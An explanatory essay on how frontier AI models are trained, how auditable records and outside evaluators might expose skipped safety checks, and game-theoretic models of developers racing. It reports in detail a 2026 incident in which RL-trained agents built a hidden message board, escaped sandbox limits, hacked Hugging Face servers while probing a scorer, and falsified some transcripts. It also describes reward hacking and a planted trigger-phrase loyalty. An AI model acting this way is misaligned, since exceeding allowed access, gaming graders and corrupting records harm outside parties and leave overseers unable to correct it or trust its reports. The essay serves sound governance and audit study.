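# Auditable AI training, AI oversight of AI, and governance under competitive pressure

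## How a frontier model is trained and where checks can fail

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and compete to release the next one first. Most of the choices that shape a finished model's behaviour are made inside the company during training, where customers, regulators and rivals have little way of checking them.

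One proposed remedy has three parts: developers would keep training records that independent auditors can test, AI systems would help check other AI systems, and some authority would have an accepted right to order a stop and the means to enforce it. Whether this could work depends first on what happens during training and where a safety check can be left out without outsiders noticing.

### From raw data to release

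The training pipeline is the sequence of data, code, computation, tests and decisions that produces a model. Details differ between companies, but the stages come in much the same order.

Training starts with data. Engineers gather text, code and images, largely from the web, and filter out what they do not want. Whether they remove material such as detailed instructions for growing pathogens matters for safety, because it is harder for a model to reproduce material it was not trained on. Until recently hardly anyone but staff could inspect that choice, and the public still cannot inspect the data. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all of which test or study AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports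 that they are allowed to see training data, source code and saved models, but only as far as each one's task requires.

The next stage is pre-training. The model is a neural network, a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. It repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each round a program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. The safety decision at this stage is whether to start a run of a given size before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. In October 2023 OpenAI described a joint board with Microsoft that approved the deployment of models above a certain capability. The board did not decide whether to train them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only after a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. Outsiders mostly learn of a run when the company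 chooses to mention it.

A pre-trained model can continue a text but is poor at carrying out long tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to make it better at them. They build environments, such as a simulated computer with a faulty program on it, and let the model attempt a task there many times. A model that uses software tools to take actions in this way is called an agent. A grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each attempt τ a score R(τ). Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the average score.

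R covers only what the grader can detect, which may not be what the designers meant. A model that scores well in a way they did not intend is reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was told to recreate a software package but instead obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Rewarding a hack makes the model more likely to hack again. The result of training therefore depends heavily on what the graders reward, and on whether anyone reads the high-scoring attempts before the model learns from them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which recommend reviewing training datasets both by hand and with AI agents, penalising attempts to hack the environment, and hiding the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before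 it acts) from automated graders. A model that is rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what pleases the grader, and monitors would then learn little from reading it.

Staff see the graders and the scores. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo, are also involved. METR will look at OpenAI's largest RL run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo receives records of the interventions staff made during training.

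While training runs, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. An investigator can compare a series of them to find when a bad behavior first appeared. Someone has to decide which checkpoints to keep and which ones outsiders may test, and a test of an early checkpoint is weak evidence about a later one. Before GPT-4o launched, more than 100 outside red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) worked with snapshots from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Apollo now gets "selected" checkpoints, so it is unknown what tests of the others would show.

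According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' published policies commonly schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it, and name conditions for halting development. The company largely decides how long the tests last and which safeguards run meanwhile. In 2025 The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of preparedness, said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Outsiders could hardly check whether he was right, because safety evaluations in the US and the UK were voluntary and the public relied on the results that the company published at launch.

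Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by their own staff, before releasing it. OpenAI employees can give such a model access to the open internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Developers have to decide how much of this access to allow and how to monitor it. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

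This is probably the stage that outsiders see least. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the new assessors can read the internal Slack. The public rules also have a gap here. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company meets California's AI transparency law and a European code of practice, deals largely with models in external use.

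The last stage is release. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The public sees this stage best, because products are released with test results and policies. By then, though, the habits that a check would look for are already in the weights. OpenAI has tried to move the checks earlier. A model now needs a safety review before it passes from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI says the advisory group "may" take part in those reviews.

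### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was behind the agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

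In May and June, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, agents had to work separately and without internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared internal service. Over the following weeks, agents built an improvised message board there and found ways onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about it, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation then under way did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out the service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and testing resumed. The leaders responsible for the repair did not know the board existed.

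The attack grew out of one of the resumed tests, ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a weakness in software. For 198 of the tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and some of these were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board on 8 July and began looking together for ways to cheat. Three outside researchers later examined the transcripts and reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some agents declined to take part and wrote in their reasoning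 that the attack was unethical.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. An early article, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described their aim as stealing solutions. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but expected a second check to disqualify them for it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack by hundreds of agents on another company did not raise their scores.

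OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the main attack and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The incident arose during testing but had roots in reinforcement learning. OpenAI later reviewed transcripts of a training run that had fed into the main model. It found that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent during the run, and that training had rewarded some of the probing. Monitors that read the chain of thought covered many training runs but not these tests. The company says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so the figure overstates what it could have caught in July.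 OpenAI has since paused some training and tightened its controls.

### The argument in five premises

The case for auditable training, AI oversight and an authority that can call a halt runs like this:

1. Competition rewards developers for skipping safety checks that outsiders cannot see.
2. Auditable records make the skipping visible.
3. The records are too large for people alone, so AI systems must help to read them, and must do it reliably.
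4. Some body with an accepted right to decide acts on what the readers find.
5. Its decisions bind rivals too.

The argument depends on all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give the whole argument about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are probably not independent, since good records would also make it easier to hold rivals to a common rule, but the calculation is still a reason not to judge the remedy by its most convincing part.

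Checks take computing power and time. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers, and stricter security has delayed research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Customers cannot tell from the finished product whether a developer ran such checks. This gives developers an incentive to skimp on them, but doesn't show that they do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks OpenAI did. He sued the company in November 2026, and in a separate statement he blamed the Hugging Face hack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. OpenAI answered that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If so, pressure common to all the labs may explain more than one company's culture does,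 though the engineering may also simply be hard for everybody.

The incident only partly supports the premise about records. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs and still could not identify the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). California's reporting law did not force disclosure either. It covers "critical safety incidents", which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. So outsiders lacked a record, but OpenAI's own staff had transcripts and early warnings, and the tests still went on. A record helps only if somebody with a reason to look reads it. It must also be accurate, and METR found that agents had falsified small parts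 of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to analyze, mostly from a single week, and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on the work. They had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. People could not have read all the transcripts in the time available, so AI help seems necessary, but AI may not be able to do the work reliably.

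Even if the readers find a problem, the company may not act on it. On 27 June people at OpenAI saw an alert and judged that no halt was necessary. The company has since built a control room that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, ITHome reports, but it is less settled who may give that order and whose order the company must accept. The Safety and Security Committee has approval rights over safety decisions, but its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told them about the earlier escapes. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Few would dispute a court's right to decide, but he filed the suit four months after the attack.

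An order from a California judge in Bonta's case would bind OpenAI, but its competitors could carry on as before. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* therefore calls for the companies to act jointly and for governments to change the companies' incentives.

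## Why competition makes developers cut checks

A safety check takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. This creates the incentives that OpenAI wants governments to change. Racing pressure is the incentive to shorten or skip a check to avoid falling behind. One way to test for it is to ask whether a developer that skips a check would run it if it had no rival. If so, racing pressure explains why it skipped the check.

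*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares a race to the bottom on safety with a price war. In both cases the companies would do better if they all held back. But a price war mostly benefits the public, whereas cutting safety can harm people who neither built nor bought the product.

A developer may also hurry for reasons unrelated to competition, such as impatience for revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the motives for hurrying in a mathematical model of AI companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Delay gives safety research more time to lower that risk. With three companies in the model, each finds another month's delay worthwhile only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (a running total of the risk) by at least about 0.083. Impatience accounts for only 0.0025 of that threshold,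 and another 0.005 arises because each company bears only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for commercial leadership.

Gan derived these figures rather than measuring them, by assuming that racing companies put half of their computing power into making models more capable and then attributing to the contest whatever the other two motives could not explain. The split helps distinguish the causes, but it is weak evidence about how large each one is at a real company.

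### A game with two developers

Suppose that developers A and B are equally able and compete for a prize worth 100, which goes to whoever releases first. Each can check its model or skip the check. If both do the same, each wins half the time. If only one skips, it wins 90% of the time. A checked model is safe, while an unchecked one has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. The numbers are invented, but they give the following average payoffs, with A's first:

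| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | 50, 50 | 10, 63 |
| **A skips** | 63, 10 | 35, 35 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by skipping the checks: 63 instead of 50 if B checks, and 35 instead of 10 if B skips. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 35 each, although each would earn 50 if both checked. Without a rival, A would check, because it would earn 100 by checking and 70 by skipping.

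Trust can't solve this version of the problem. Askell and colleagues point out that a developer's choice depends partly on how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate. If A thinks B will check with probability t, checking is worth 50t + 10(1 − t) to A and skipping is worth 63t + 35(1 − t). Skipping is worth more at every value of t, even t = 1, when A is certain that B will check.

If the chance that an unchecked model causes a disaster rises to 50%, A earns only 45 by skipping alone, so it would rather check if B does. But if B skips, A still gets 25 by skipping and only 10 by checking. There are now two stable outcomes, both checking and both skipping, and A will check only if it is more than 75% confident that B will. Once the chance of disaster passes 80%, A does better by checking, whatever B does.

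In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a more realistic game, where two firms can speed up or pause at any time. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at every stage is not stable. In between, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and neither firm can bring about the better outcome alone. In one example, if the rival always races, the leading firm's payoff is 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down first.

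Others doubt that even an enormous risk would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), each player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it, so the loss doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once there are more than a certain number of firms, all of them race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across a wide range of mental work), even when reaching it has negative expected value. Whether risk deters a developer depends on whether its own restraint lowers the total risk by much, because it gains little by holding back if its rivals are likely to cause the disaster anyway.

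Experiments with people playing such games also provide some evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game by Domingos and Han in which a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and unsafe moves can make the company lose everything it has earned. Only the company that took the risk bears that loss, whereas real developers would share a catastrophe with everyone else, so they have less reason to be careful than these players had.

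### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

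A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1, so more enmity or more teams means less safety.

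Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake as long as es is no greater than Δ, so the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead builds an AI with an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

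With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows nothing about capabilities gains little from a small cut in safety, since its rival could be far ahead or far behind. Once two teams know they are close, a small cut can decide the race, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead. But when μ and e are both low, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own.

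The gap between the best two teams also tends to shrink as more teams compete. With μ = 2, the average gap is two thirds with two teams and one third with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Gan's results are less uniform. If every additional company adds its own hazard, each company may slow down a little, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

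### Capability and safety effort

In Armstrong's model, teams learn about capability, but not about how much safety their rivals have chosen. An auditor could confirm that a developer had run its checks without revealing how well its system performed, so Armstrong's model gives no reason to keep safety effort secret. It does give auditors a reason to be careful about what they publish, because the results of a dangerous-capability test also show rivals how capable a developer's system is.

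Later work weakens the case for secrecy about capability too. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their race between two states, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where k is capability minus safety and m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time at m = 1 and 98% at m = 20. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing the information makes the race riskier only when m is high. They cite the Manhattan Project, in which the US did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.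 In commercial AI, a small lead may decide little if customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later.

Fudenberg and Koh give a stronger reason for openness. In their model, two firms can agree to keep pace with safety research and threaten to race if either breaks the agreement. The threat works only if each firm can see the other pulling ahead. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, that firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the time it takes to detect a rival's progress. When the risk of disaster is low enough, though, the firms race even if they can detect each other's progress immediately.

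The two results differ mainly because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. AI developers compete again with every new model, so the repeated game probably describes them better, unless a single breakthrough decides the race.

### When skipping stops paying

Auditors and courts can change the payoffs. Let G be what a developer gains by skipping a check, p the chance that someone detects it, and F the penalty. Skipping pays only if

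G > p × F.

In the original two-developer game, with a 30% chance of disaster, G is 13 if the other developer checks and 25 if it skips. Audits raise p and law raises F:

| | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Enough if the rival checks? | Enough if the rival skips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audits, weak law | 10% | 50 | 5 | No | No |
| Strong audits, weak law | 40% | 50 | 20 | Yes | No |
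| Weak audits, strong law | 10% | 200 | 20 | Yes | No |
| Strong audits, strong law | 40% | 200 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

An expected penalty of 20 also means that A will run its checks if it is more than about 42% confident that B will do the same, whereas before no amount of confidence was enough. An audit that both developers find credible therefore makes skipped checks more likely to be detected and gives each developer a reason to expect the other to check.

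Larger penalties can't fully replace audits. Even an enormous fine has no effect if skipped checks are never detected. A company also can't pay more than it has, which Askell and colleagues give as a reason companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures. If a court could collect at most 50, the chance of detection would have to be at least 50% to deter a developer whose rival skips its checks.

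A fine may also come after the race is over. In the model in *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023), a regulator instead slows down a company it catches behaving unsafely. A company slowed to half the speed of a safe rival still wins a third of the time. *Both eyes open* also warns against paying private regulators only for the violations they catch. A regulator good enough to scare every company into behaving safely would then earn nothing, so it would have little reason to stay good. It proposes paying regulators by default and withholding the money from those that miss unsafe behaviour they should have found.

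A rule's effect also depends on what it covers. When Gan raises every company's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25%, the companies race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same 25% share and a common rule on speed, the chance is 4.1%. The exact figures depend on Gan's scenario, but a developer that must run a check can still rush any work the rule doesn't cover.

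### Objections

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is mostly because regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures. The same forces could restrain AI developers if customers could recognise an unsafe model, and if the people it harmed could win compensation that the company could afford to pay. This probably works for everyday faults, since a coding assistant that keeps breaking programs will lose customers, but it works less well for a rare disaster that mainly harms people who are not customers. Askell and colleagues also note that companies that enter a market late often do better than the first. If that holds for AI, racing pressure is weaker than in these models.

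A developer with a clear lead may have time to be cautious. In Armstrong's model, a lead of at least e allows total safety, but only if the leader knows it has that lead. A three-month lead also leaves time for only three months of checks, and those behind must stay careful as well. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap between bitter rivals increased the risk.

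Others defend racing on the grounds that someone less careful will otherwise win. Fudenberg and Koh name Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen among those who have argued that a rival will keep going if one side slows down. Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes and disputes. The worry has some basis, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

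Racing reduces the risk of disaster only if the rival is much more dangerous and racing makes a large difference to who wins. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it takes its time and 30% if it races, while its rival's chance is 60%. If the careful developer takes its time and wins half of the races, the total risk is 35%. If racing lets it win 90%, the risk falls to 33%. But if the rival speeds up in response and the careful developer wins only 70%, the risk rises to 39%. Even at 90%, racing increases the risk if the rival's chance of disaster is 50% instead of 60%. The winner must also be able to stop the loser from building the same thing a few months later.

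Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a believable commitment to go slower can lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when one of two level companies slows slightly, the other always does the same. With three companies, the rivals slow down only if the prize is more than three times what a surviving company is worth without it, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and assigns racing a safety level of 0.85, where 1 is a complete moratorium. If that means an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and the harm to a country from losing the race without a disaster is less than 30% of the value of winning, neither of two equal countries would gain by breaking a joint moratorium, even if doing so guaranteed victory.

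Racing also leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if new systems replace old ones twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research. A developer that races to keep a careless rival from winning therefore becomes less careful. It may also be wrong that the rival is careless, since it has little way of knowing which checks the rival ran.

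## What makes a training run auditable

A training run is auditable if an independent party can test claims about it against evidence that the developer cannot secretly alter. Suppose a developer announces that it removed instructions for growing pathogens from a model's training data. To test this claim, an outsider needs to see what the filter removed and to know that nobody altered the evidence afterwards. Evidence of which checks a developer ran usually stays inside the company.

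### Auditability and related terms

A training run can be transparent, traceable, reproducible, verifiable or auditable without being all five, although people often use these words almost interchangeably.

Transparency means the developer discloses something. A company that publishes a model's weights is transparent about the weights. Anyone can download and test them, but they can't find out what data the model was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI.

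Traceability is the ability to work back from a model's behaviour to the data, settings and decisions behind it, and to the people responsible. This is possible only if someone recorded that information. Outsiders cannot trace a model whose weights are open but whose training data is undisclosed. A company can also keep thorough internal records and disclose none of them, which makes the model traceable only within the company.

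A run is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get much the same model. Good records don't guarantee this, since the other team also needs the data, the code and enough computing power. Developers rarely share training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index. Even with all of these, a large run seldom repeats exactly, because thousands of chips add numbers in a slightly different order each time and the rounding differences accumulate.

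A claim is verifiable if someone can prove it without relying on the developer's word. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so a team with a large enough computer could repeat the run. But if the new weights came out slightly different, the team could not tell from the difference alone whether the consortium had also used unpublished data.

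For a training run to be auditable, an auditor must be able to examine evidence that bears on the claim being checked. Verifying one claim may not help with the one that matters. A developer could prove which dataset it used but refuse to let anyone open it, and then nobody could check it for pathogen instructions. The evidence need not be public, and nobody has to repeat the run. Financial auditors similarly test a company's accounts against invoices and bank statements that they don't publish.

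### What the record contains

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail, a chronological record of technical events and human decisions in which later tampering is detectable. The record runs from data collection to the period after release. Engineers already use software that logs settings and scores, but it often omits who approved a change and why. The audit trail therefore includes approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control, with conditions or a time limit) and attestations (signed statements, for example that testing is complete), each with a named owner and a reason.

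Their framework covers human feedback and the reward models that developers train on it. For agents that learn in simulated environments, the record would also need the environments and graders. A full record might look like this:

| Stage | Entries | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, licences, filters, dataset versions, models used to generate data | Whether the filter ran on the data that the model learned from |
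| Pre-training | Code version, settings, computing power used, who approved the start | Whether the run stayed within its approval |
| Reinforcement learning | Versions of environments and graders, scores, agent transcripts | Which behaviour earned rewards |
| Checkpoints | Fingerprint of each file, time of saving | Whether the auditor has the model that the developer saved |
| Changes during the run | Restarts, new settings, removed data, altered graders, who decided | What staff noticed and how they responded |
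| Tests | Test plan, test versions, results, known limits | Whether the planned tests took place, and on which checkpoint |
| Internal use and release | Access granted, monitors in use, approvals and waivers | Who let the model through, and on what conditions |

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A developer can publish a checkpoint's hash on the day it saves the file without releasing the model. An auditor who later receives the file and computes the same hash can tell that it is the same file, but not whether the model is safe.

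Hashes can also protect the order of the log. In the demonstration software by Ojewale and colleagues, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is the hashing method and eᵢ is the content of entry i. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one stored with entry 6. This chain has a weakness, though. It starts from a fixed public value and involves no secret, so a developer that controls the whole file could change entry 5 and recompute every hash after it. It could also delete the last ten entries, and the rest would still pass the check. To rule this out, the developer has to lodge the latest hash regularly with someone outside the company, such as a timestamping service. Ojewale and colleagues include this as an option.

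Agent transcripts need protection from the agents as well as from staff, since METR found falsified passages in some of the Hugging Face transcripts. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI now recommends keeping agent transcripts in write-once storage, where files can be added but not changed or deleted. This doesn't prevent an agent from writing something false, so a program the agent can't access should record what the agent does.

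Old transcripts can also be used to test new safeguards. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its current monitors to determine how early they would have caught it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An outside auditor with the same transcripts could repeat that test.

### A bill of materials from a neutral observer

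Ojewale and colleagues leave most of the recording to the organisation that trains or uses the model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns it to the platform where the model is trained. The platform produces an AI bill of materials, which lists what went into the model.

An engineer submits a dataset, a starting model and the settings, but cannot run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and records the software and hardware used. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, writes the bill of materials and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the platform holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the platform signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. If the developer later replaces the dataset or the model, its hash won't match the one in the document.

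Developers usually publish a description called a model card alongside a model. They write it by hand, and readers have to trust it. With AIBoMGen, readers have to trust the platform instead, which is an improvement only if the platform is independent of the developer. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to produce the bill of materials, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The training jobs were tiny and ran on a computer with one consumer graphics card. Larger files would take longer, but hashing takes little computation compared with training, so speed is probably not the main obstacle at larger scale. The ban on the developer's own code is a more serious obstacle. AIBoMGen allows only a few approved types of training in one software framework, whereas frontier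 developers constantly rewrite their training code. They also train in data centres that they own or rent, so a neutral platform would have to run inside the developer's own systems or take over a large part of them. Vandendriessche and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept that is not ready for production use.

### Testing the record on hard cases

The first example is a flawed grader, such as the one that rewarded OpenAI's agent for copying a software package. If the record holds only average scores, the hack looks like progress. With the grader's code and the transcripts of high-scoring attempts, an auditor can read what the agent did, or rescore the attempts with a stricter grader and look for those that do well only on the original. If one high-scoring attempt in 1,000 is a hack, a random sample of 3,000 such attempts has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Saved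 checkpoints help show when the habit began. The auditor also needs the grader's version number, because developers alter graders during a run, and an auditor who has only the final version might never see the fault.

The auditor can still miss a hack that looks like good work. If the agent writes code with a subtle flaw that neither grader detects, every entry in the record will be accurate, but none will reveal the flaw. The record should therefore include a description, written before the run, of the behaviour the designers wanted. Without one, an auditor may be unable to tell whether a strange solution was a hack or simply clever.

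A hidden loyalty is harder to find. Suppose an employee adds documents to the training data that teach a model to favour a particular politician, but only when a certain phrase appears. If the employee adds them after someone has approved the dataset, the hashes of the approved version and the version used in training will differ, and the log may identify the person responsible. But if the documents were already in the dataset when it was approved, the hashes will match, and the system built by Vandendriessche and colleagues would sign an accurate bill of materials for the corrupted model. They acknowledge that harmful data in a valid format would get past their system, because it does not check the data's quality or the intent behind it.

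To find the loyalty, an auditor would have to search the data itself or discover the trigger by testing the model. The record is more useful after that, because if it lists which models generated training data for which others, the auditor can find every later model that learned from the corrupted one. But if a company's leaders want the loyalty themselves, they can approve the data and record an innocent-sounding reason for it.

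The last case is a safety test that managers drop to meet a launch date. Ojewale and colleagues would have them record a waiver with a name, a reason and a limit on its scope or duration. Managers who drop a test quietly will not do that, so the auditor has to notice the missing test. If the developer logged its test plan beforehand, the auditor can look for a planned test with no result, followed by an approval to release. Software could make the omission harder by not registering a release until the log holds a result or a signed waiver for every planned test. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar rule that requires an approval before any deployment.

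This works less well if the developer ran the test carelessly or never planned it. A team that spends an afternoon on a test that needs two weeks can still mark it complete, though an auditor might notice from the times and the computing power used. Motives are harder still to establish. A developer may call the test redundant in the waiver when the real reason for skipping it was the launch. Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes, so an auditor would have to interview the people involved. Even so, a record probably helps more here than with a hidden loyalty, because the auditor knows from the test plan what to look for.

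### How much developers disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which in 2025 added questions and covered companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI came in the middle. Among the developers of open models, DeepSeek and Meta scored poorly.

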